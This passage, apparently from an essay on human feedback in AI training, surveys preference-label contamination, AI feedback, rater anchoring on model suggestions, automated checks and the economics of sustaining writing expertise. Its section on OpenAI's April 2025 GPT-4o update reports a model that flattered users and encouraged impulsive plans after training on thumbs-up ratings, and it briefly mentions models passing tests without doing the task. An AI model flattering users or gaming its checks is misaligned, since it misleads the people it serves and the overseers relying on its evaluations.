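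The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues made the labels on close calls unreliable, whereas Wu reversed all of them. A reward model can average out unreliable labels, but consistently reversed labels train it to score the worse answer higher. Copying labels from a chatbot whose judgments differ from people's would be more like Wu's test. Contractors may also be more likely to ask a chatbot about close calls, although neither experiment tested that.

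Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the problem. In another part of the study, Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and many praised features of the answer they had rejected.

### Mixing human and model-made preferences

Model-made preferences can be useful when a developer collects them openly and checks them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and generated preferences on a fixed budget. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30. A generated one cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For the generated comparisons, one model wrote the conversations and two possible answers, and another judged each pair 32 times in randomised order,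 with the majority verdict used as the label.

Models trained on a few hundred dollars' worth of generated data did far better than those trained on human data that cost the same. For helpfulness, human data overtook generated data only at $13,000, and only for two of the three trained models. For summaries, it never did. However, another AI model judged the results, and it might have the same preferences as the models that produced the data. Its choices matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the researchers' choices matched each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

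Banerjee and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data, which comes closer to contamination. Judging by their prices, about 40% to 87% of the comparisons in these mixtures were generated. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two pure sources. In one case, a model trained on mixed summary data won 52% to 56% of its comparisons, versus 59% with human data alone and 72% with generated data alone.

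This comes closest to directly demonstrating that mixing harms training, but the generated comparisons used different prompts and answers from the human ones, which may have caused part of the loss. A closer test would keep the prompts and answers the same, replace a known share of honest choices with a chatbot's, and train a model on each version. Until someone does that, the claim that copied choices can reverse what a model learns rests on the arithmetic and on Wu's experiment with close calls.

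Careful checking seems to matter more than whether a person or a model made the first judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that well-structured, verified preferences substantially improved reward models on every benchmark tested, and that different language models had their own strong labelling biases. A developer who knows that a model made the labels can look for those biases, or have the model judge each pair 32 times for a cent or two. When a contractor secretly copies a chatbot, the developer pays the human price for one unchecked judgement and has no record of which labels to check.

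## Experiments that replace or assist human raters

Developers no longer need to pay a person for every judgement of a model's answer. Another model can judge the answer, a rater can judge it with a model's help, a program can sometimes test it, and chatbot users rate answers without pay. In the experiments so far, people still chose the standard the model had to meet, and they usually supplied the labels researchers used to check the result.

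### Models that judge by written principles

AI feedback replaces the rater who picks the better of two answers. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model first used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful prompts, and the researchers trained it to imitate the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices trained a reward model, as human choices would. The model replaced human raters only in judging harm, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

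For the library notice, a principle might be to prefer the answer with fewer unsupported facts. The judging model reads the principle, the prompt and both notices, and estimates how likely each notice is to be the better one. A one-sentence principle can decide thousands of comparisons this way, so bad wording can cause thousands of errors.

Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. The 2026 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues helps explain why, since AI-generated comparisons usually did better than human ones that cost the same.

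### Training without outside labels

Developers have usually trained the judging model on human preferences too, so AI feedback often passes on older human judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to do without those judgements as well, citing unreliable human supervision as their reason. Jiaxin Wen, the first author, had led the study in which raters approved persuasive wrong answers.

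The researchers started with models that had learned only to predict text. Such a model has already read a great deal about honesty, helpfulness and correct arithmetic, so they looked for a set of labels that made sense together according to the model. They scored each set as follows:

U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − I

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. If the model predicted each of four labels with 90% probability, the sum would be −0.42. If it only guessed, giving each label 50%, the sum would be −2.77. Calling every answer correct would also make the labels easy to predict, so the formula counts contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and B better than A.

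Nobody can try every combination of thousands of labels, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, and the model predicts its label from those already in place.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search continues.

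With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1% chance at the 2,560th. Accepting such changes early lets the search move away from its random starting point.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and measured how often they judged new examples correctly.

| Judgement | Trained on reference or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
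|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The third row matters most for paid raters because its first figure comes from training on real people's choices. But each training pair had only one person's choice, while a majority vote of four people decided the correct answers in the test. Training on the model's own labels therefore worked better than training on single, noisy human labels for predicting a small panel's majority choice. A developer that paid for several careful judgements of each pair might have done better than 65.5%.

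In the last row, five annotators identified the male author only about 60% of the time, so their labels were too inaccurate to have trained the model to the level it had already reached.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 comparisons without human help, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a chat assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from a reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus, and people did not compare the two assistants' answers, so the result does not show that users would find them equally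 good.

The method fails when the model has no basis for predicting what someone wants. The researchers showed this by inventing a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asking the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance. They also say people would still have to write the principles for a real assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

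Telling the model to prefer poems about the sun would presumably solve that problem. Editorial taste is often harder to put into a sentence. A newspaper can write a rule against puns in headlines, but an editor who feels that a paragraph comes too late may only be able to offer examples. Experiments like this one suggest that developers will need fewer people to apply familiar standards but will still need people for standards that nobody has written down.

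### Raters who consult a model

A developer can also keep human raters and use models to extend their work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers at Skywork AI started with 40 million public preference pairs of uneven quality and kept 26 million.

People verified a small set under a strict protocol. They could use search engines, leading chatbots and models specialised in mathematics or code. For factual questions they had to search, and for code they had a model run it. They could not leave the decision entirely to a model, and the paper counts their labels as human.

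The researchers trained a reward model and tested it on this verified set. Where it made mistakes or had low confidence, they searched the unverified collection for similar pairs. They retrieved up to eight if the model gave the response people had chosen a probability of 50% or less, and two if the probability was 80%. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers had about one million pairs.

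People did no further work on the remaining millions of pairs. Reward models from the first stage checked the existing labels, and language models decided many of the disputed cases. Because the first million included pairs labelled by models, people verified the equivalent of less than 4% of the final collection.

That small share seems to have mattered a great deal. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The researchers then varied what the people had to work with, starting from a score of 71.0:

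| What the people could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| also a model's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| also search engines and leading models, under the full protocol | 3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three batches of data had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not reflect a real improvement. Raters who worked the traditional way, only reading two answers and choosing one, added little that the researchers could detect. The large gain came from people who had tools, time to check and detailed instructions, but many contractors lack the time and the instructions.

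The experiment can't show whose judgement produced that gain, because a rater who asks a chatbot and agrees with it may have checked its reasoning or simply accepted it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how far people move towards a model's suggestions. They recruited 410 people on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations in two cities. The main experiment used conversations about health and Covid vaccination in New York. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal. A theme counted if at least three people chose it.

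Without suggestions, the group's choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. In other groups that saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. All five people agreed on 8% of the suggested labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A vendor that treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality would have concluded that the work had improved.

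The suggestions also changed the findings. People identified only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data when they worked unaided, but 19 when they had GPT-4's text suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong and missed labels. The same model scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

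People with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. Having to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may have slowed them down.

These results don't contradict Skywork's. Looking up a fact or running code gives a rater evidence independent of the model's opinion, whereas a suggested theme gives only that opinion. Many of Skywork's benchmarks also include questions with correct answers, and the conversation themes had none. Judging the tone of a condolence letter is more like choosing a theme than checking a fact. Schroeder and colleagues warn that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but they did not test this. A developer could reduce the risk by recording each rater's choice before showing the model's, and could learn from how often raters then changed theirs.

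### What a program can check

In mathematics and programming, automatic tests already replace many human judgements. The same tests can produce preference data, with a correct answer as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether anyone would want to read the poem. Word limits, required headings and banned phrases are equally easy to check, but they rarely determine whether writing is good.

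Advice is also difficult to reward. Whether someone should leave a job depends on facts the chatbot may not have, and the result may take years to appear, too late to be a practical training reward.

Rubrics narrow the gap by splitting one vague judgement into several smaller ones. Some of these are almost mechanical, such as whether a notice gives the right dates, but others remain as vague as the original. If a rubric for a condolence letter requires a sympathetic tone, the model applying it still has to judge sympathy, and may do so by counting stock phrases. Rubrics clearly helped in the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, but the trained model still scored well under half the available marks.

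Rubrics don't always save labour, either. If a rubric takes ten hours to write and an answer takes five minutes to read, the rubric saves time only if training uses it on more than 120 answers. That is likely when a model makes many attempts at each prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons can also score any number of answers, and sometimes does so better than a rubric-based model. On a test of whether answers followed precise instructions, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 66.2% for its model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on preferences, and 54.4% for a rubric-based model with 72 billion.

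Automatic tests therefore shift human work earlier in the process. Someone has to devise the problem, write the tests or the rubric, and notice when a model passes them without doing the intended task. Lambert reports that, apart from collecting preferences, developers now rely on people mainly to write prompts and supply tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### Users as unpaid raters

Chatbot developers collect ratings from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by showing two answers and asking which is better. These ratings cost almost nothing, and they come from people who know what they wanted. Some developers use them for training, and others only to compare models.

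This went wrong for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

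The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

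OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.50, while users' ratings score them 0.50 and 0.95. If users' ratings make up 25% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.61. If a second change raises their share to 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.65. The order reverses at 40%, which examining either change alone would not have revealed.

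OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The results of its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations tested specifically for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

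This is the developer's own early assessment, and several things changed at once, so it does not establish how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. It does describe a real case in which a few experienced people noticed a fault in tone that a larger number of ordinary users had not reported. These people were OpenAI's own model designers, not hired writers, but they used the kind of judgement that editors are paid for. In response, OpenAI promised to give such impressions more weight and to let them block a release even when users' ratings are good.

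### Experts who can no longer find failures

Specialists face a different limit, because it becomes harder to write stumpers, the prompts that make a model fail, as models improve. Dzieza interviewed a contractor with a master's degree in linguistics who had written rubrics steadily for a year. Late in 2025, the contractor noticed that the model found the correct papers whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at best. His colleagues had the same experience, and the project ended. When Dzieza spoke to him, he had been out of work for five months, and the new projects he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

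The linguist who told The Information about GPT-5 also started at three or four a week, so the two accounts may come from the same person. A biologist interviewed by The New York Times similarly found it harder and harder to catch models making mistakes.

Meanwhile, revenue at Mercor, a training-data vendor, rose 70% to $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% of it from model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

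On one reading, developers are using up human expertise one field at a time. Dzieza expects each kind of job to last only until models can imitate the work. Vendors' sales could still grow for years as they move from linguists to nurses and teachers, then fall when few fields remain. The linguist's experience fits this reading well, because the client ended the project instead of paying more for each rubric.

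By contrast, Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable, because every job will need its own agents and someone will have to evaluate them. He had a financial interest in this view, as he was announcing a $750 million investment in Mercor. But the argument is plausible where standards differ between employers. As with the preference for poems about the sun, a general model can't know what a bank considers a good client letter until somebody at the bank explains it. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to AI start-ups and large companies.

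Total sales can't settle the question. If a linguist paid by the hour takes a week instead of two days to write a rubric, the developer spends more per rubric even though each hour of expertise yields less. Sales may also grow faster than contractors' pay. Mercor now pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and it expects its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of its services, to reach 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains a direct cost, they could then receive at most 44% of revenue, and revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same. A record of whether developers hire from the same profession again after a new model comes out, and for how many hours, would be better evidence, but vendors have not published one.

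Writing may not follow the linguist's pattern. He and his client could both tell when the model had found the right paper. A dull but accurate paragraph doesn't fail any such clear test, so a developer can't easily tell when to stop paying editors or prove that it should keep paying them.

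## Economic models of how writing expertise is renewed

AI developers can have plenty of skilled raters today and still run short in twenty years. Layoffs of writers add to the supply of raters almost at once, but a lack of beginners reduces it only years later, when older writers retire and too few experienced people can replace them.

### A glut before a shortage

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how slowly the loss appears. Suppose a country has 100,000 professional writers whose careers last 25 years on average. About 4% leave each year, so the profession needs 4,000 entrants a year to stay the same size. If E people enter each year and a share x leaves, the number of writers after t years is:

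N(t) = E/x + (100,000 − E/x) × exp(−xt)

If employers cut the number of entrants to 1,000, E/x is 25,000. About 75,000 writers remain after ten years and 59,000 after twenty. If employers also lay off 4% of writers each year, the exit rate doubles to 8% and only about 52,000 still have writing jobs after ten years. But a data vendor can still hire the laid-off writers, because they have not retired.

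| Years after the cut | In writing jobs | Laid off, not yet retired | All trained writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 71,000 | 15,000 | 86,000 |
| 10 | 52,000 | 23,000 | 75,000 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 29,000 | 59,000 |

Layoffs only move people from the second column to the third. The total shrinks because too few beginners arrive, and it would shrink just as fast if nobody lost a job. A vendor that recruited laid-off writers would have a growing pool to recruit from for about 21 years, while the total number of trained writers fell by two fifths. This assumes that people keep their skills after leaving the profession, which is optimistic over two decades.

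The number of experienced writers takes even longer to fall. At the start, about 67,000 of the 100,000 had entered the profession at least ten years earlier. Ten years after the cut, that number is unchanged, because the missing beginners would not yet have ten years' experience. It then falls to about 50,000 by year twenty. A vendor that accepted only veterans would therefore get no warning from its applications during the first decade. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes the same point about professions in general, and adds that checking each piece of work will cost more as the number of qualified people shrinks.

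Higher pay would eventually attract new writers, but it can't produce experienced ones quickly. If annual entry returned to 4,000 after year twenty, the country would still have only about 72,000 trained writers by year thirty.

### Beginners who have jobs but learn less

Counting entrants may make the profession look healthier than it is, because a beginner who hands the difficult parts to a chatbot gets less practice. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a model of how firms replace their senior staff, measures this with an index that amounts to:

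pipeline = juniors × share of work they do unaided × share of tasks AI can't do reliably

The number of juniors and the share of tasks beyond AI's reach are both relative to their levels before AI. Suppose a magazine keeps half its juniors, they do half their work unaided, and the share of tasks beyond AI's reach halves. The magazine's capacity to produce senior editors, as measured by the index, falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one eighth of its level before AI.

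This result depends on the assumption that people become experts only by practising tasks AI can't do, which is questionable for writing. A reporter who writes hundreds of routine stories about council meetings may learn to notice what a press release leaves out. If so, the index wrongly gives that practice no value, and automating the routine stories does more harm than the result implies.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar problem, the "missing junior loop", in which automation removes the routine work that gives people the experience to check AI's output. It proposes realistic simulated practice as a remedy. For editors, this could mean correcting old drafts and comparing their changes with an experienced colleague's.

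### Learning from the best editors

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, argues that automation can damage expertise even if every beginner finds a job, because it may change whom beginners learn from.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert runs one project containing N routine tasks. Machines do I of these tasks and novices do the other N − I. Novices learn by working beside an expert and become equally skilled. Since each working expert trains more than one novice, the best methods spread, and in the long run output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per period. A higher θ means the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

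Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings. They also can't borrow, because a lender can't verify or repossess what they will learn. They can pay only by accepting low wages, which can't fall below zero.

Now suppose machines take over a further Δ tasks. Each leading expert hires fewer novices, and the others find work with weaker experts. After s periods, output relative to what it would have been without the change is:

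(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θ − 1) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θs)

Here m/h is a machine's productivity relative to a novice's. The first term is the gain from using better machines, and the second is the gain from weaker experts starting projects with the novices who have become available. Both gains are immediate. The third term shrinks every period as the best methods spread more slowly.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1, m/h = 2, θ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5. Compared with output without the extra automation, output is 68% higher at first, 41% higher after one period and 19% higher after two. The advantage is gone by the third period, and after four periods output is 16% lower. If people care enough about future income, they would have been better off without the extra automation.

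The slowdown depends mainly on experts being unable to run more projects. If AI frees enough of an editor's time to run two magazines, she might train more beginners, and good practice would spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like beginners losing their places than experts taking on more projects, but acknowledges that the evidence does not show where those beginners went.

In publishing, the loss might occur when an editor who used to mark up three assistants' copy has only one assistant and a chatbot, and the other two assistants work for company blogs where nobody edits them closely. Employment statistics would not change. But writers can also learn from authors they never meet, because much of an author's skill is visible on the page. Ide considers independent practice a poor substitute for a mentor. The supporting evidence comes from young software engineers, who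 received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and two colleagues study a different loss in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A person who works hard on a charity's funding appeal learns what suits that charity, and also something about persuasion that others can use. In the model, people ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. When AI gives them advice about their own situation, they make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

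General knowledge also goes out of date. Its precision X, roughly how accurate it is, changes as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

E is the community's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge that effort yields, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes. As AI becomes more accurate, total effort falls and general knowledge settles at a lower level.

Whether writing expertise can disappear altogether depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value here is 4, at which a 10% smaller reward would cut effort by about a third.

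The threshold elasticity of 4 comes from how effort changes when little knowledge (X) is left. The effort needed to maintain knowledge is then proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 6, halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort made to an eighth, so knowledge keeps falling. If it is 2, the effort made only halves, and knowledge recovers. When the elasticity is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI always makes knowledge collapse, whatever the starting point. When it is below 4, knowledge survives, but very accurate AI still leaves people worse off in the long run.

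Nobody has shown whether the elasticity of writers' effort is above or below 4. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training makes doctors' effort less elastic, and writers have no such requirement. But many people write stories and poems for almost no reward, which suggests that their effort does not depend heavily on reward.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises the model for relying on an unmeasured elasticity and on the increasingly hard to defend assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge, where knowledge still declines but never reaches zero.

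Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model makes one decision about effort and then disappears, leaving no older people to teach younger ones. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results on stability. Ide's model includes two generations at once, and automation still does damage in it, but by a different mechanism and without a collapse.

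### Whether young people are losing entry-level jobs

The fear of a future shortage rests on the premise that AI is closing off the jobs in which people learn. The strongest support comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others:

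0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

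This is the pattern in the example of the 100,000 writers, but much milder. If entry fell by 19% instead of 75%, the profession would have about 94,000 writers after ten years and 90,000 after twenty.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had diverged by 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, but they do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education may be a rival explanation or part of how AI affects jobs, since models are good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. The occupations had also followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the study's payroll records than in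 national surveys.

The records cover only full-time employees, so they leave out freelance copywriters. A beginner's first paid work might be a short blog post, and clients now commission far fewer of those.

Danish evidence suggests that AI is not the cause of the decline in early-career employment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, and linked their answers to official employment records up to December 2024. They found the same decline in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced their early-career employment any more than other workplaces.

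This is a serious challenge to the claim that employers are replacing beginners with chatbots. But an agency that never adopts a chatbot may still need fewer juniors if its clients start using one to write their own copy. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that they would miss employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. Their records ended two years ago, when models were much weaker.

Research elsewhere is similarly divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not clearly more for junior posts than for senior ones. It also cites German research that found no statistically significant link between exposure to AI and young people's employment after allowing for remote work and the recession. Remote work seems to explain less in the American payroll records, where allowing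 for it reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. They asked whether the managers would use AI instead of hiring a beginner, and randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points less willing to use AI when the work required judgement. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners.

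Managers may not act on these intentions. If they do, junior writers will keep the work that requires judgement and lose the simpler work that used to prepare them for it. Wang and colleagues found signs of this change in American job advertisements, where employers altered the tasks in junior jobs as well as the mix of junior jobs they offered.

Hiring of young people has probably weakened in work that AI can do, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. None of these estimates covers only young writers. Data on enrolment in journalism and writing degrees and on the number of junior newsroom posts would test the premise more directly.

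### How many good writers training needs

Even a much smaller writing profession might supply enough people for AI training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors, and 18 writers produced enough edits to train a useful reward model. If developers wanted the best 5,000 writers in the example, they would need the top 5% at the start and the top 8.5% after twenty years. That is only a slightly lower standard if writers are as skilled as before. Under Ide's model they may not be, because the best 5,000 could be weaker if fewer of them had learned from excellent editors.

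A shortage would appear sooner in small languages and specialist fields. If a language had 200 professional writers and lost them at the same rate, it would have about 117 after twenty years. A vendor that needed 100 writers would then have to hire about 85% of those left.

People also learn to write well without being paid for it. The creative writing students and graduates whose judgements differed from ordinary readers' were mostly too young to have developed their taste over long careers. This suggests that universities could keep supplying people who can judge literary prose, as long as students still enrol when there are few paid writing jobs. There is less reason to expect a steady supply of people who can fact-check or cut a report to length, since few people do these things for pleasure.

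Vendors could also train their own raters. Turning a beginner into a good editor would take much longer than the one day of training that professional evaluators received, and a rival vendor could then hire the trained editor without having paid for the training.

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, expects AI training to become a prestigious career. Talented young people might then enter it directly, so the decline of copywriting would matter less. Low pay and sudden dismissals make this hard to believe for writers, and confidentiality agreements stop them from showing anyone their best work. A prestigious career would need something closer to the visible, verifiable record of people's past decisions that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes.

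It is also unclear whether someone can become a good judge of writing mainly by judging. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the future of creative work, describes a new kind of apprenticeship in which juniors assess what AI produces and a senior colleague teaches them how. That could work well for spotting clichés, but a person who has never had to revise their own work may not know what to suggest instead.

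### Who would pay to train writers

Acemoglu has proposed that people bargain collectively over the data they produce. If writers won higher pay, developers would bear the cost and more young people might enter the profession. But writers have little bargaining power during a glut, because a vendor can replace anyone who refuses its terms. American antitrust law also restricts independent contractors from setting prices together. Writers would have more bargaining power once they were scarce, but much of the damage to the profession would already have happened.

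AI companies could instead employ writers directly. A staff of 500 at $100,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.5% of the estimated $10 billion-plus that developers spent on training data in 2025. Experienced writers could teach newcomers and see how their judgements affected the model. But developers often need a particular skill for only a few weeks. Direct employment would also add little to the supply of writers, since a staff of 500 with 25-year careers needs only about 20 new people a year.

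Paid apprenticeships would increase the supply of writers more directly. Funding two-year apprenticeships at $60,000 a year to replace the 3,000 missing entrants in the example would cost $360 million annually. That is less than 4% of the same $10 billion, so the developers could afford it together. But each developer would do better if the others paid, because it could still hire the graduates. The benefit would also take a decade or more to arrive, and nobody knows how much human feedback models will need by then.

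Publishers and agencies could train more beginners within their existing work. *The Capability Transfer* recommends that firms let juniors do some of the tasks AI can't handle, without AI's help. The junior's work will be weaker in the short run, and the employer may lose the junior to a competitor just as it improves. A newspaper that is already cutting staff has little reason to accept either.

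Ide suggests that governments subsidise junior posts with good mentors, support apprenticeships, or tax or limit some uses of AI for entry-level work, but only where there is evidence that a tool weakens learning enough to outweigh its benefits. That evidence does not yet exist for writing. Subsidising every junior post could also waste money, because what matters in Ide's model is access to the best experts. *Dream machine* reports that some states have begun attaching training credits to their incentives for AI investment. It warns against programmes that teach people to use AI without teaching the underlying craft.

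Acemoglu and colleagues consider a more drastic policy. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, governments would temporarily ban AI agents while shared knowledge recovers, then permanently cap their accuracy. Everyone who uses AI would then get worse advice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* argues that making AI deliberately imprecise is politically and competitively infeasible in most cases, and recommends investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge. Newspapers and publishers already do some of this work, and supporting them could also preserve places where young writers learn from editors.
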